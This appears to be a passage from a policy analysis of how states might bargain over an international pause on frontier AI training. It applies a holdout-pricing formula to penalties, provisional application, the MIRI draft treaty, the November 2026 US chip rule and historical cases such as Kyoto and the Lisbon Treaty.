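When the signatories offer payments, the last state loses nothing by refusing. In the five-state example, it can ask for 6 because it can reject every offer, keep racing and end up where it was before the talks. Supporters of pressure want to change what happens if the talks fail. The signatories could penalize the last state for refusing, or prepare to pause without it.

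### How a penalty lowers the price

Suppose that after a refusal the four signatories impose a penalty, such as a trade ban, that costs the last state p and costs the four q between them. Failure now leaves the last state with −p and the four with −q, instead of zero for each side. An agreement avoids both losses, so the surplus grows to S + v + p + q. The last state still gets its fallback plus a share β of the surplus, and the transfer becomes

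t = βS − (1 − β)v − (1 − β)p + βq

With S = 16, v = 4, β = 1/2, p = 8 and q = 2, the penalty lowers the price from 6 to 3. If both sides expect the penalty, they settle and the four never have to impose it.

The penalty also hurts the four, by an amount q, and this pushes the price back up because a side that would suffer from a breakdown has more reason to give way. With equal bargaining strength, a penalty lowers the price only if it hurts the last state more than it hurts the four. Against the patient last state from the earlier table, which wins 66 percent of the surplus, the penalty must hurt the last state almost twice as much as it hurts the four. If the last state retaliates and the four lose another 6, q rises to 8 and the price returns to 6.

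The formula also assumes that the four would carry out the penalty. When Nash extended his method to threats in 1953, he assumed that each side had to carry out its threat if the talks failed. Nothing forces governments to do that. Once the last state has refused, the four would have to give up 2 to punish it, and they might prefer not to. If both sides think there is only an even chance of the penalty, p and q count for half as much and the price is 4.5.

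A penalty puts just as much pressure on a state with a fair claim to compensation. Without a penalty, a state that would lose 2 from the pause could ask for 9. If it is threatened with a penalty that would make it lose 20 and the four lose 2, it signs without compensation, because losing 2 is better than losing 20. The four then have a member that has been worse off since it joined and will want to cheat or leave as soon as the threat weakens.

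### Pausing with four

The four can also improve their own fallback by starting the pause without the last state. Let w be their joint gain from doing so, and f the last state's gain from their restraint while it keeps training. The transfer is then

t = βS − (1 − β)v − βw + (1 − β)f

With w = 6 and f = 5, the price falls only to 5.5. The four states' better fallback lowers the price by 3, but the last state can now free-ride, which raises it by 2.5. In the earlier example with a threshold of four, w and f were both 8, so the price didn't change.

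Starting early is still worth more to the four than the small change in price suggests. If the talks fail, they have a partial pause worth 6 instead of nothing. The last state also has good reason to believe that they would start, since they would be better off doing it. They can add a penalty as well, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with countries outside it:

| If the talks fail | The last state gets | The four get | Price of the last signature |
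|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Everyone races and the four impose the penalty | −8 | −2 | 3 |
| The four pause alone | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| The four pause alone and impose the penalty | −3 | 4 | 2.5 |

For the United States and China, the values of w and f depend on diffusion from the leader to the follower, which shrinks as the gap closes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, about twice the present gap, if Chinese laboratories could not follow so closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models and reusing efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. The article concludes that if the United States restricted compute or automated AI research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, so it could regulate without necessarily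 needing an agreement with China. This argument is about slowing down, though, and a leader that stops altogether still eventually loses its lead.

American policymakers may not accept even the milder claim. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recounts asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. Qian got no clear answer, but infers from the range of American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government with that view will put w near zero regardless of benchmark results, and China would have little reason to believe that the US might start alone.

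### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention already lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can end its provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 shows that an agreement can operate for decades without formally entering into force. It was to enter into force once governments with 85 percent of the founders' foreign trade had accepted it, but acceptances never reached that threshold. Eight governments, including the United States and Britain, began applying it provisionally in January 1948. Others joined them, and the agreement was still being applied provisionally when the World Trade Organization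 took over in 1995. No government could hold up the tariff cuts by withholding the last acceptance. But governments that already had the benefits had little reason to complete the formalities.

Four states could apply a pause provisionally in the same way while the fifth argued about terms. Their fallback might then get worse with time, as it does for any state that pauses early. Suppose the fifth state gains so much ground that a breakdown would leave the other four worse off by 2 than if they had never started. Then w = −2, and if f is still 5, the price rises to 9.5. It would be safer for the four to begin with the parts that don't set them back in the race, such as setting up the inspectorate and agreeing its methods. They could also halt training only for a fixed period, which would limit how much ground they could lose and how long the fifth state could free-ride.

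Other agreements start with the states that are willing to join. The 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines needed any 40 ratifications, and it entered into force in 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. A country that clears and destroys its mines protects its own civilians whatever others do, so w was high from the beginning. But a pause among states with little frontier AI would give them little protection.

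### What the MIRI draft would do to outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combines an early start with penalties. The United States and China would be the initial members of its Executive Council, and the drafters expect a coalition that includes both to attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer benefits for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions where those were not enough.

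The main duties run from entry into force. Within 120 days, under Article V, each party would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities and register them. Several other articles deal with states outside the agreement:

- Article I reserves for parties the right to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
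- Article VI sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval.
- Article X encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI activities in non-party countries, but doesn't oblige them to.
- Article XII lets a party act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to. The party may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, but outside emergencies it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

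The commentary on Article VI says states have a positive incentive to join because parties have the right to make and own chips without provoking such a response. Outsiders could still rent computing power in the parties' monitored data centres, though the drafters say parties could ban this too.

The presumption of denial is probably the most believable of these penalties, because the holdout gets no chips unless someone decides to approve a sale. Most threats require governments to make a new and painful decision after a refusal. Sellers would still lose sales, so some of them would press for exceptions.

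A threat of military action against a strong holdout is much harder to believe. If the holdout has nuclear weapons, q could be a nuclear war. Parties to the draft promise not to treat proper action under Article XII as a provocation or retaliate for it, but that promise wouldn't bind a holdout, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it.

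These articles could work reasonably well against a third country once the United States and China had both joined. The drafters think such enforcement would be needed, because without it the next competitor would probably catch up with the two countries in a couple of years. The articles offer little help if one of those two is the holdout. The council also takes its proactive decisions by consensus, so either country could block measures against itself after joining.

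### Throttling as a threat to China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China, the state that matters most to Washington, will not agree to pacing (a deliberate slowdown of frontier AI) if the deal puts it permanently in second place. They say the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which China agrees to slow down and the United States stops holding back Chinese AI.

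A pause that freezes everyone's position is worth less to the follower, which gives up its chance to overtake. China's v in the formula could therefore easily be negative, and it would demand correspondingly more to join. Throttling raises v, because second place inside an agreement looks less bad if continued racing would leave China even further behind. The United States could also raise v by offering terms that let China catch up, but those terms would reduce the United States' own gain.

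Sources disagree about how much throttling would hurt China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help. If so, p is large. Sun (2026) objects in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen China's incentives to acquire AI capabilities, because they deepen the dependence that drives those incentives. Sun's argument bears most on the long run. Even if China will not need American chips in ten years, a threat to cut them off next year can still frighten it, but Washington could not use that threat to sustain a pause for decades.

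Beijing may already be reducing its exposure. The United States began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case in January 2026. Esposito and Sergi (2026) report in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that China's government indicated it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, although Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million. A government that turns down chips it could use accepts slower progress now in return for a smaller p later.

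Throttling also gives China no reason to sign unless signing would end it. In the formula, p is the difference between how the United States treats China if it refuses and how it treats China if it signs. A restriction that stays in place either way adds nothing to p, however painful it is.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States imposed a restriction of this kind on 16 November 2026. According to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence under the new rule before they can rent out advanced chips on a large scale to a company whose head office is in China, Macau or any other place subject to an American arms embargo. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences. Chinese companies had been renting abroad the processors they could not import.

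NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that shipments to American-owned companies in the five countries need no licence if the companies meet reporting requirements. The rule also exempts some commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. Existing data centres have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to obtain approval, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

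China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the ministry's complaint that the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached.

China has carried out such a warning before. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and a month later China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Both sides then shelved their measures in a trade truce. China had also suspended but not repealed a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces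 Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Each country can hurt the other, and each has held back because of what the other might do. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 Washington was not answering Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions, for fear of upsetting the truce. Just before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump put off tougher chip limits and said he didn't want to "insult China". Beijing had an equally strong reason for restraint, as an economist quoted by The Straits Times warned that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce.

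The costs also fall on countries the United States would want as partners in a pause. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian companies with data-centre business fell by nearly 20 percent the day after the announcement, and that Singapore opened talks with Washington about how the rule would apply. In China, the Hang Seng Tech Index lost 13 percent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, though a spying scandal around Nvidia was unsettling investors at the same time. American sellers lose too, and Nvidia's former chief executive had estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. All of these losses except China's belong in q.

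The episode only partly tests Goldstein and Salib's proposal. The United States wrote the rule to close a loophole and did not offer to lift it in return for a pause. China's reply was also about chips. The exchange makes it easier to believe that the United States would impose a penalty, but it gives little evidence about whether it would remove one.

There is reason to doubt that it could. The rule appeared while the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were openly quarrelling over chip exports, and a researcher told CNA that China did not know whom in Washington it could talk to. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were signalling that they would push for stricter chip controls. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block export licences for advanced chips. If it became law, a president could promise China chips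 in return for its signature and then be unable to deliver them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and predicts something in between. A control that is only partly enforced and that nobody can reliably lift would be almost useless as a threat.

### If the United States refuses

Most proposals for pressure assume that the United States has already signed, but it may well be the holdout. In November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

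China's strongest penalty would be to cut off minerals. The rare-earth controls of 2025 ended in a truce under which Washington shelved its rule on subsidiaries, so this kind of pressure can win concessions. But shelving one export rule is far easier than halting frontier AI training, and a long embargo would badly hurt China too. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, argues that the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China does on the world economy. McFaul also puts the cost to the United States of a sharp break with China at more than $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade. That is a serious loss, but a government that thinks it is winning the most important race of the century might accept it.

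Other countries could refuse to supply the machines and components that American AI chips need, or close their markets to American AI services. Many of the countries best placed to do this rely on the United States for their defence, so their q would be very high. If a penalty would cost the United States 3 and its partners 6, the price of the American signature under the formula rises from 6 to 7.5, so the partners would do better to make no threat.

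Starting without the United States could further weaken the other four's bargaining position. Suppose a pause by the four is worth only 1 to them, because most frontier training continues, while the United States gains 9 from extending its lead. The compensation it requires to sign rises to 10. The four would still rather pause alone than race, and the United States knows it. In that case they would bargain better under a treaty that could not start without American ratification, because the United States could no longer refuse to sign and free-ride on their pause.

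## What pivotal parties have obtained, in treaties and in experiments

In the five-state example, the last state obtained anywhere from nothing to 18 for its consent, depending on patience, threats and the order of events. Nobody can measure these in advance for an AI pause. But a few real agreements have depended on one party's consent, and what that party asked for and received gives some idea of what is realistic. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the best documented of these.

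### How the American exit made Russia indispensable

The Kyoto Protocol committed industrialised countries to limits on their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. It would take effect 90 days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. An official table listed each country's share of those emissions. The dates below come from United Nations treaty records, and the forest allowances were concessions made in 2001.

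| Country | Share of 1990 emissions | Forest allowance (million tonnes of carbon a year) | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | none | never |
| Russia | 17.4% | 33 | November 2004 |
| Japan | 8.5% | 13 | June 2002 |
| Canada | 3.3% | 12 | December 2002 |
| Australia | 2.1% | 0 | December 2007 |

The treaty needed states with 55 percent of the emissions to join. As long as every industrialised country was willing, no single state could block it, not even the United States. In March 2001, the new American administration declared its opposition. The remaining countries held 63.9 percent, which was 8.9 points more than the treaty needed. Russia's share was almost twice that margin, and without Russia the others could reach only 46.5 percent.

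With 8.5 percent of industrialized countries' 1990 emissions, Japan fell just short of being able to block the Kyoto Protocol alone, but it could have done so with Canada or Australia. Japan ratified on 4 June 2002, and the next day Australia's prime minister announced that his country would not. Australia's refusal left the remaining states 6.8 points above the threshold for entry into force, so Japan would also have become pivotal if it had not already ratified.

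The original threshold passed the spare-weight test easily, but failed it once a single member left. For the treaty to survive the loss of its largest member without giving anyone else a veto, the drafters would have had to subtract the two largest shares from the total, giving a threshold of about 46 percent.

### What Russia, Japan and Canada got at Bonn and Marrakesh

The protocol left most of its detailed rules for later, and most signatories were waiting for those rules before they ratified, so countries with bargaining power could ask for changes to almost anything. Ministers met in Bonn in July 2001 and again in Marrakesh that autumn. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20 October* (2001), Russia, Japan, Canada and Australia knew the treaty needed them and used this, both separately and together, to reduce what they would have to accept in order to ratify. Only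 Russia was pivotal on its own, but the four held 31.3 percent between them and belonged to the same loose alliance, the Umbrella Group.

Their clearest gains concerned forests. The new rules let countries count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets. UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), a decision by the members of the UN climate convention, lists the maximum for each country. As a general guide, the negotiators discounted the absorbed carbon by 85 percent and capped the credit at 3 percent, but they took "national circumstances" into account.

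The countries with leverage benefited from those circumstances. Japan's allowance equalled about 4 percent of its 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and Canada's almost 10 percent, when each had promised to cut its greenhouse gases by 6 percent. Germany emitted nearly as much as Japan but received 1.24 million tonnes of carbon a year, compared with Japan's 13 million. Sweden and Finland, though heavily forested, received 0.58 million and 0.16 million. European governments had wanted to restrict forest credits, so their low figures partly reflect their own preferences. Still, Russia, Japan and Canada received 58 million of the roughly 70 million tonnes on the list.

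The Bonn agreement limited Russia's forest management credits to 17.63 million tonnes a year, about 2.7 percent of its 1990 emissions. Russia asked for more at Marrakesh, although most other countries considered the Bonn agreement closed. On 9 November, a draft in UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) raised the limit to 25 million tonnes. A version dated the next day raised it to 33 million. Both drafts describe the new figure as correcting an error. The official conference report, UNFCCC (2001), records that Peter Hodgson of New Zealand, which belonged to the Umbrella Group with Russia, had prepared the text after consultations. The conference adopted it on the morning of 10 November.

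The Umbrella Group also rejected a package that every other group had accepted two nights earlier, and got a softer one. Japan won a fast procedure for restoring a country's right to trade emissions after a suspension. Countries would have to report how far they relied on trading and whether their climate policies hurt developing countries, but they would not lose their trading rights for failing to report.

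They did less well on enforcement. Russia wanted countries to be able to trade without accepting the compliance system, but the final text still required them to accept it. Australia and Russia also failed to remove a rule that let one member bring a complaint against another. Earth Negotiations Bulletin judged that the European Union and the developing countries got almost everything they wanted on compliance.

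The forest credits greatly reduced the treaty's direct effect. In *Evaluating the Bonn–Marrakesh agreement*, Den Elzen and De Moor (2002) calculated that with the credits, the industrialised countries other than the United States would emit about half a percent less than in the base year, compared with over 4 percent less without them. This estimate covers every country's credits, so it slightly overstates the effect of the holdouts. Den Elzen and De Moor also estimated that the American exit had a much larger effect than any concession.

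Many observers in Marrakesh thought the treaty's main value was the precedent it set for joint action, which would survive even if the first cuts were tiny. That would explain why the supporters accepted the holdouts' demands. In the bargaining formula, S was large and mostly independent of the detail that the holdouts wanted to weaken. A party that wants an agreement for its own sake can concede most of the terms and still prefer signing to having no agreement.

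### The World Trade Organization and Russia's ratification

The concessions persuaded Japan and Canada to ratify within about a year, but not Russia. By mid-2003, the industrialised countries that had ratified accounted for about 44 percent of the group's 1990 emissions, and the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia's larger forest allowance was already in the rules and didn't depend on when, or whether, it ratified, so Russia could ask for something else without risking the allowance. The other parties would have done better to make the larger allowance expire unless Russia ratified by a certain date.

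Russia next wanted the European Union's consent to its membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which it had first applied to join 11 years earlier. In October 2003, the EU had set six conditions, all about opening Russia's energy market, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* (2004). The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian makers of metals and chemicals an unfair advantage.

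The EU and Russia signed a deal on Russia's WTO entry in Moscow on 21 May 2004. AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004) reports that the EU stopped insisting that Russia raise its energy prices to world levels. Russia promised to raise its industrial gas price from about $27 per 1,000 cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010. Western Europe was paying $110 in 2004. The state gas company Gazprom kept its export monopoly. President Putin said that the EU's concessions could not fail to improve Moscow's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and that Russia would speed up its ratification.

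He added that parliament would have to decide. In early October the chairman of one of the parliamentary committees involved still expected the process to last until spring 2005. The lower house, the Duma, approved the treaty on 22 October by 334 votes to 73, and the upper house did so five days later by 139 to 1, according to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* (2004). Russia submitted its ratification on 18 November, and the Kyoto Protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

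The Russian opposition had looked strong before that. Putin's own economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, compared the treaty to the gulag and to Auschwitz, and members of parliament close to the oil and metals industries lobbied against it. Under the Schelling conjecture, a negotiator would point to such opponents at home while asking for better terms. But the opposition gave way within weeks once Putin decided. *Russia* (Buchner and Dall'Olio 2004), a study of the domestic players, also finds that the president's role was key. The EU made concessions partly because it could not have been sure in May that the opposition would give way.

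### How much of Russia's price was holdup

Russia would probably have gained from the treaty even without these concessions. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already left them about 30 percent lower. It could sell the difference to countries over their limits. A few weeks before the Moscow summit, Åslund (2004) argued in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe* that ratification would cost Russia nothing and could earn it billions of dollars. Eurasia Daily Monitor concluded afterwards that Putin had won substantial concessions for backing a treaty he favoured anyway. If that is right, Russia obtained all of these concessions through holdup.

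Illarionov had one good objection, however. The United States would have been the largest buyer of spare allowances, and Den Elzen and De Moor also expected a low allowance price without it. The American exit therefore strengthened Russia's position by making Russia pivotal and by reducing v, Russia's own gain from joining. A lower v raises the price in the formula.

Russia also had less reason to hurry than the EU. The emission limits applied only from 2008, so Russia lost few sales by ratifying in 2004 instead of 2002. The EU had wanted the treaty in force in time for the Johannesburg summit of September 2002, and every year of uncertainty made it harder to plan for the cuts.

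Russia obtained less than its position would suggest. The larger forest allowance gave it an extra 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but a surplus of 30 percent already amounted to around 700 million tonnes a year. The concession that caused so much anger in Marrakesh therefore added about 8 percent to what Russia could sell, in a market with few buyers.

The gas deal is harder to judge. Before the summit, Åslund proposed what he considered a natural compromise, in which Russia would raise its domestic gas price by about 20 percent a year for five or six years, to $68–82. Russia promised increases of only 10 to 13 percent a year. The gap between these figures is a rough measure of what ratification was worth to the EU. It probably overstates that value, because Åslund also thought the EU's demands went beyond WTO rules and rested on weak arguments, so the EU might have dropped some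 of them whether or not Russia ratified. The EU also gained a commitment on gas prices that it had not had before.

Russia also waited a long time for its main goal, WTO membership. The EU had removed only one of several obstacles. Russia still needed agreements with the United States, China and others, and it joined only in 2012. But the link between the two issues was no secret. RFE/RL cites Boris Makarenko, a Moscow political analyst, who claimed that the two sides had agreed in advance to exchange the energy demands for ratification.

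Not all the countries that the concessions brought in stayed. Canada, which had received a forest allowance, missed its target by a wide margin and left the treaty in 2012.

### Maryland and the western lands

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, needed ratification by all 13 state legislatures. Congress sent them to the states in November 1777. By early 1779, every state except Maryland had ratified them.

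Maryland, whose own borders were fixed, objected to the claims that Virginia and several other states made to land far to the west. Virginia could sell land to pay its war debts and keep its taxes low, and Marylanders feared that their people would move there. Maryland wanted the western lands to belong to all the states together.

Maryland held out for two years before ratifying the Articles of Confederation, and won its main demand. New York offered to give up its western land claims in 1780, and Congress promised to use any ceded land for the common benefit and form new states there. Virginia offered its territory north-west of the Ohio River in January 1781. Maryland's legislature agreed to ratify a month later, and its delegates signed on 1 March.

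This was a large concession, but all 13 states shared in the land, including those that had ratified without waiting for it. Some leading Marylanders also stood to gain personally, because they held shares in companies that had bought western land directly from Native Americans. Virginia's offer required Congress to treat those purchases as void. Maryland therefore won what other states without western land also wanted, but not what would have enriched a few of its citizens.

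The war probably hastened Maryland's ratification of the Articles of Confederation. British ships were raiding the Chesapeake, Maryland wanted French naval help, and the French minister took the opportunity to urge it to ratify. A party that holds out because it can wait loses that advantage when something else gives it a reason to hurry.

The two-year delay in ratifying the Articles of Confederation did limited harm because Congress was already governing, though badly, without them. Similarly, states applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally.

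### One president and the Lisbon Treaty

The Lisbon Treaty, which reformed the institutions of the European Union, needed ratification by all 27 members. Governments signed it in December 2007. Irish voters rejected it in June 2008, and the other members responded with assurances on Irish taxation, neutrality and abortion law. They also agreed that every country would keep a member of the European Commission, which the treaty would have shrunk. Ireland voted again in October 2009 and accepted the treaty. Poland's president signed it a week later.

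That left the Czech president, Václav Klaus. Both houses of the Czech parliament had approved the treaty months before, but it needed his signature and he disliked it intensely. In early October, when almost everyone else had ratified, he made a new demand for an exemption from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so that Germans whom Czechoslovakia had expelled after the Second World War could not use the Charter to reclaim property.

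The other governments had good reason to settle quickly, because Britain was due to hold an election within months and the Conservatives had promised a referendum if the treaty was not yet in force. At the end of October, the 27 governments agreed to extend to the Czech Republic a protocol on the charter that Poland and Britain already had, and to attach it to the next treaty that admitted a new member. Klaus signed on 3 November, the day the Czech constitutional court cleared the treaty, and it took effect on 1 December.

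He had the strongest position in this account. He was the last of 27, he seems not to have wanted the treaty at all, and his partners faced a deadline. Yet he obtained only a promise of a clause with little practical effect, and the clause was never adopted. The European Parliament opposed the protocol in 2013, and a new Czech government dropped the request in 2014.

Part of the explanation may be that Klaus's position was weaker at home than it looked abroad. His government and parliament wanted the treaty, and he would have found it hard to refuse for long after the court had ruled. A modest concession gave him a way to sign. The case also shows the risk of accepting a promise that others must ratify later, because whoever accepted it has no bargaining power left by then.

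### What India obtained for the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 copied Kyoto's threshold almost exactly, requiring at least 55 parties with at least 55 percent of emissions, but it counted emissions from the whole world. Developing countries therefore had some of the bargaining power that Russia and Japan once had. Chan, an Oxford researcher who had advised Pacific island delegations, reported in April 2016 that the think tank Third World Network was urging them to keep that power by putting off signing until rich countries delivered the money and technology they had promised. Chan found this unsurprising, given how well holding out had worked for others under Kyoto, and thought that entry into force within a year was unlikely.

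India seemed well placed to bargain over ratifying the Paris Agreement, since it was the fourth-largest emitter and wanted to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control the trade in nuclear materials and technology. China blocked a discussion of India's membership in June 2016. Grist, an American environmental news site, reported soon afterwards that India was no longer sure it could ratify the agreement that year.

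India ratified the Paris Agreement on 2 October 2016 without gaining membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It attached a declaration stating its assumption that clean technology and finance would be available from around the world, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to provide them. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

India's official share of emissions was only about 4 percent, and the Paris Agreement could take effect even if countries with 45 percent of emissions stayed out. The United States and China, with 38 percent between them, had joined together in September, and the European Union and others were about to follow. India could perhaps have delayed the start by a few weeks, past that November's climate conference in Marrakesh and the American election, but it could not have prevented it.

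Ratifying also committed India to little, because each country set its own target under the Paris Agreement. Countries that waited would have no say in the early decisions. Chan had noticed the same effect under the Kyoto Protocol. Once Russia had ratified, other countries had nothing to gain by waiting, and about 30 ratified within a year, in time to attend the first meeting as full members.

This comparison is the best evidence that bargaining power comes from the threshold and the set of willing states, not just from a country's size. Under a similar rule, on a similar subject and with many of the same governments, a large emitter that tried to attach a condition got almost nothing when the others could meet the threshold without that country. The comparison is imperfect because the Paris Agreement also required much less of its members.

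### Holdouts in the laboratory

Treaties leave the most important number unknown, which is the least the holdout would have accepted. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets it.

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, modeled a game on land assembly. One player, like a developer, had to reach agreement with several others before anyone could share in the surplus. Any of the others could delay, hoping for a better offer, and the delay also affected the rest of the group. The six versions differed in how the players bargained, how many rounds they had and how much delay cost them. Holding out was common in all six and, on average, raised the earnings of the players who did it.

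The models discussed earlier are therefore right about the direction of the effect. People without any training in game theory see that waiting can benefit them, and they are usually right. Signatories therefore cannot count on a holdout to learn from experience that waiting is a mistake.

Other experiments suggest an upper limit to what a pivotal party can win. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept the offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. In hundreds of experiments since the early 1980s, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 percent, and the other player has rejected offers of less than 20 percent about half the time.

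Suppose the four signatories of the pause behaved like that. If the last state demanded 80 percent of the surplus of 20 and the four refused half the time, the last state would get 8 on average. If it asked for an even split, it would get 10 with little risk. The last state would therefore do better with the smaller demand, and the transfer of 6 in the basic example is more plausible than the maximum of 16.

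Veto players do get more than an even share, though. In *Veto power in committees*, Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010) had groups of three divide money by majority vote, and in some groups one member could block any division. Those groups took longer to agree, and the players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the player with one. A veto was especially valuable to a player who could also make the proposals. This result favours a rule that the existing signatories, or a neutral chair, write every draft that goes to the last state.

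Only some of these experimental results should carry over to governments. The dislike of a lopsided deal probably does, because a president has to defend the terms to voters who share that dislike. Impatience matters in both settings. But laboratory players are strangers with a few dollars at stake, and most never meet again, whereas governments deal with each other constantly. A state that extracts concessions for joining a pause may face retaliation in the next trade talks, so it has a reason to ask for less. Its partners have a reason to refuse, because giving in may invite demands on other subjects.

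The experiments also left out many of the moves that decided the historical cases. No player could bring in an unrelated dispute about gas prices, promise a later protocol or appeal to a court at home. The players knew what an agreement was worth. Governments negotiating over AI would be less sure, so their talks could fail more often than those in the experiments.

### How often parties use a veto

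A more recent case gives a rough estimate of how often holdup occurs. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, all 30 members had to ratify. The 28 members other than Turkey and Hungary did so within about three months of the signing of the accession protocols, apparently without asking for anything.

Finland joined NATO in April 2023, but Sweden waited almost another year. Sweden tightened its terrorism laws, as Turkey had demanded. Turkey's parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and within days the United States approved a $23 billion sale of F-16 fighters that Turkey had been seeking since before Sweden applied. Hungary approved Sweden's membership in February, three days after it agreed to buy four Swedish fighters. Both countries had to pay for their aircraft, so what they gained was permission to buy them. Turkey got that permission from the United States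 rather than from Sweden.

The Articles of Confederation, the Lisbon Treaty and this round of NATO enlargement gave a veto to 13, 27 and 30 parties respectively. Five of those 70 parties, or about 7 percent, held back after signature and received something: Maryland, Ireland, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Hungary. If each state whose ratification a pause needs has an independent 7 percent chance of holding out, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with two required states, 30 percent with five and 86 percent with 27.

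A random sample of treaties would almost certainly give a rate lower than 7 percent. People remember the agreements counted here partly because somebody held them up, and treaties that the last required party ratified without delay get less attention. The same bias affects the size of the concessions, since a holdout that asked for a minor favour and got it would rarely make the news.

Other gaps, however, make the record understate the risk of holdup. Parties with a veto often get what they want while negotiators are still writing the text. Poland and Britain secured their protocol on the Charter of Fundamental Rights before the Lisbon Treaty was signed, so a count of concessions to late ratifiers would not include it. Some agreements never reach signature because a needed party demands too much, and others have low thresholds for entry into force because the drafters saw the danger. Most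 importantly, none of these treaties asked a leading power to stop work on a technology it considered decisive. A government with that much to give up would have more reason to refuse and a better excuse for demanding large concessions.

The concessions in these cases were closer in size to the moderate ones in the models than to the extreme ones. No holdout took everything its partners stood to gain. Most of the concessions also required little of whoever made them: dropping a trade demand with a weak legal basis, making a promise that later lapsed, or selling weapons at full price. The largest sacrifice was the forest credits in the Kyoto Protocol, which took nothing from any government's budget but weakened the treaty itself.

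## Which states an AI pause could not do without

Russia's bargaining power over the Kyoto Protocol came from its share of emissions. For an AI pause, the nearest equivalent is a country's share of the world's AI compute, and the United States and China together hold more than four-fifths of that compute. If the treaty set a threshold based on this share, any level worth considering would give the United States a veto. China might also have one, depending on how the treaty counted compute.

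### Compute by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) gives the older estimate, with about 75 percent of the computing performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. The Chinese figure may be too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted similar data, warn that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

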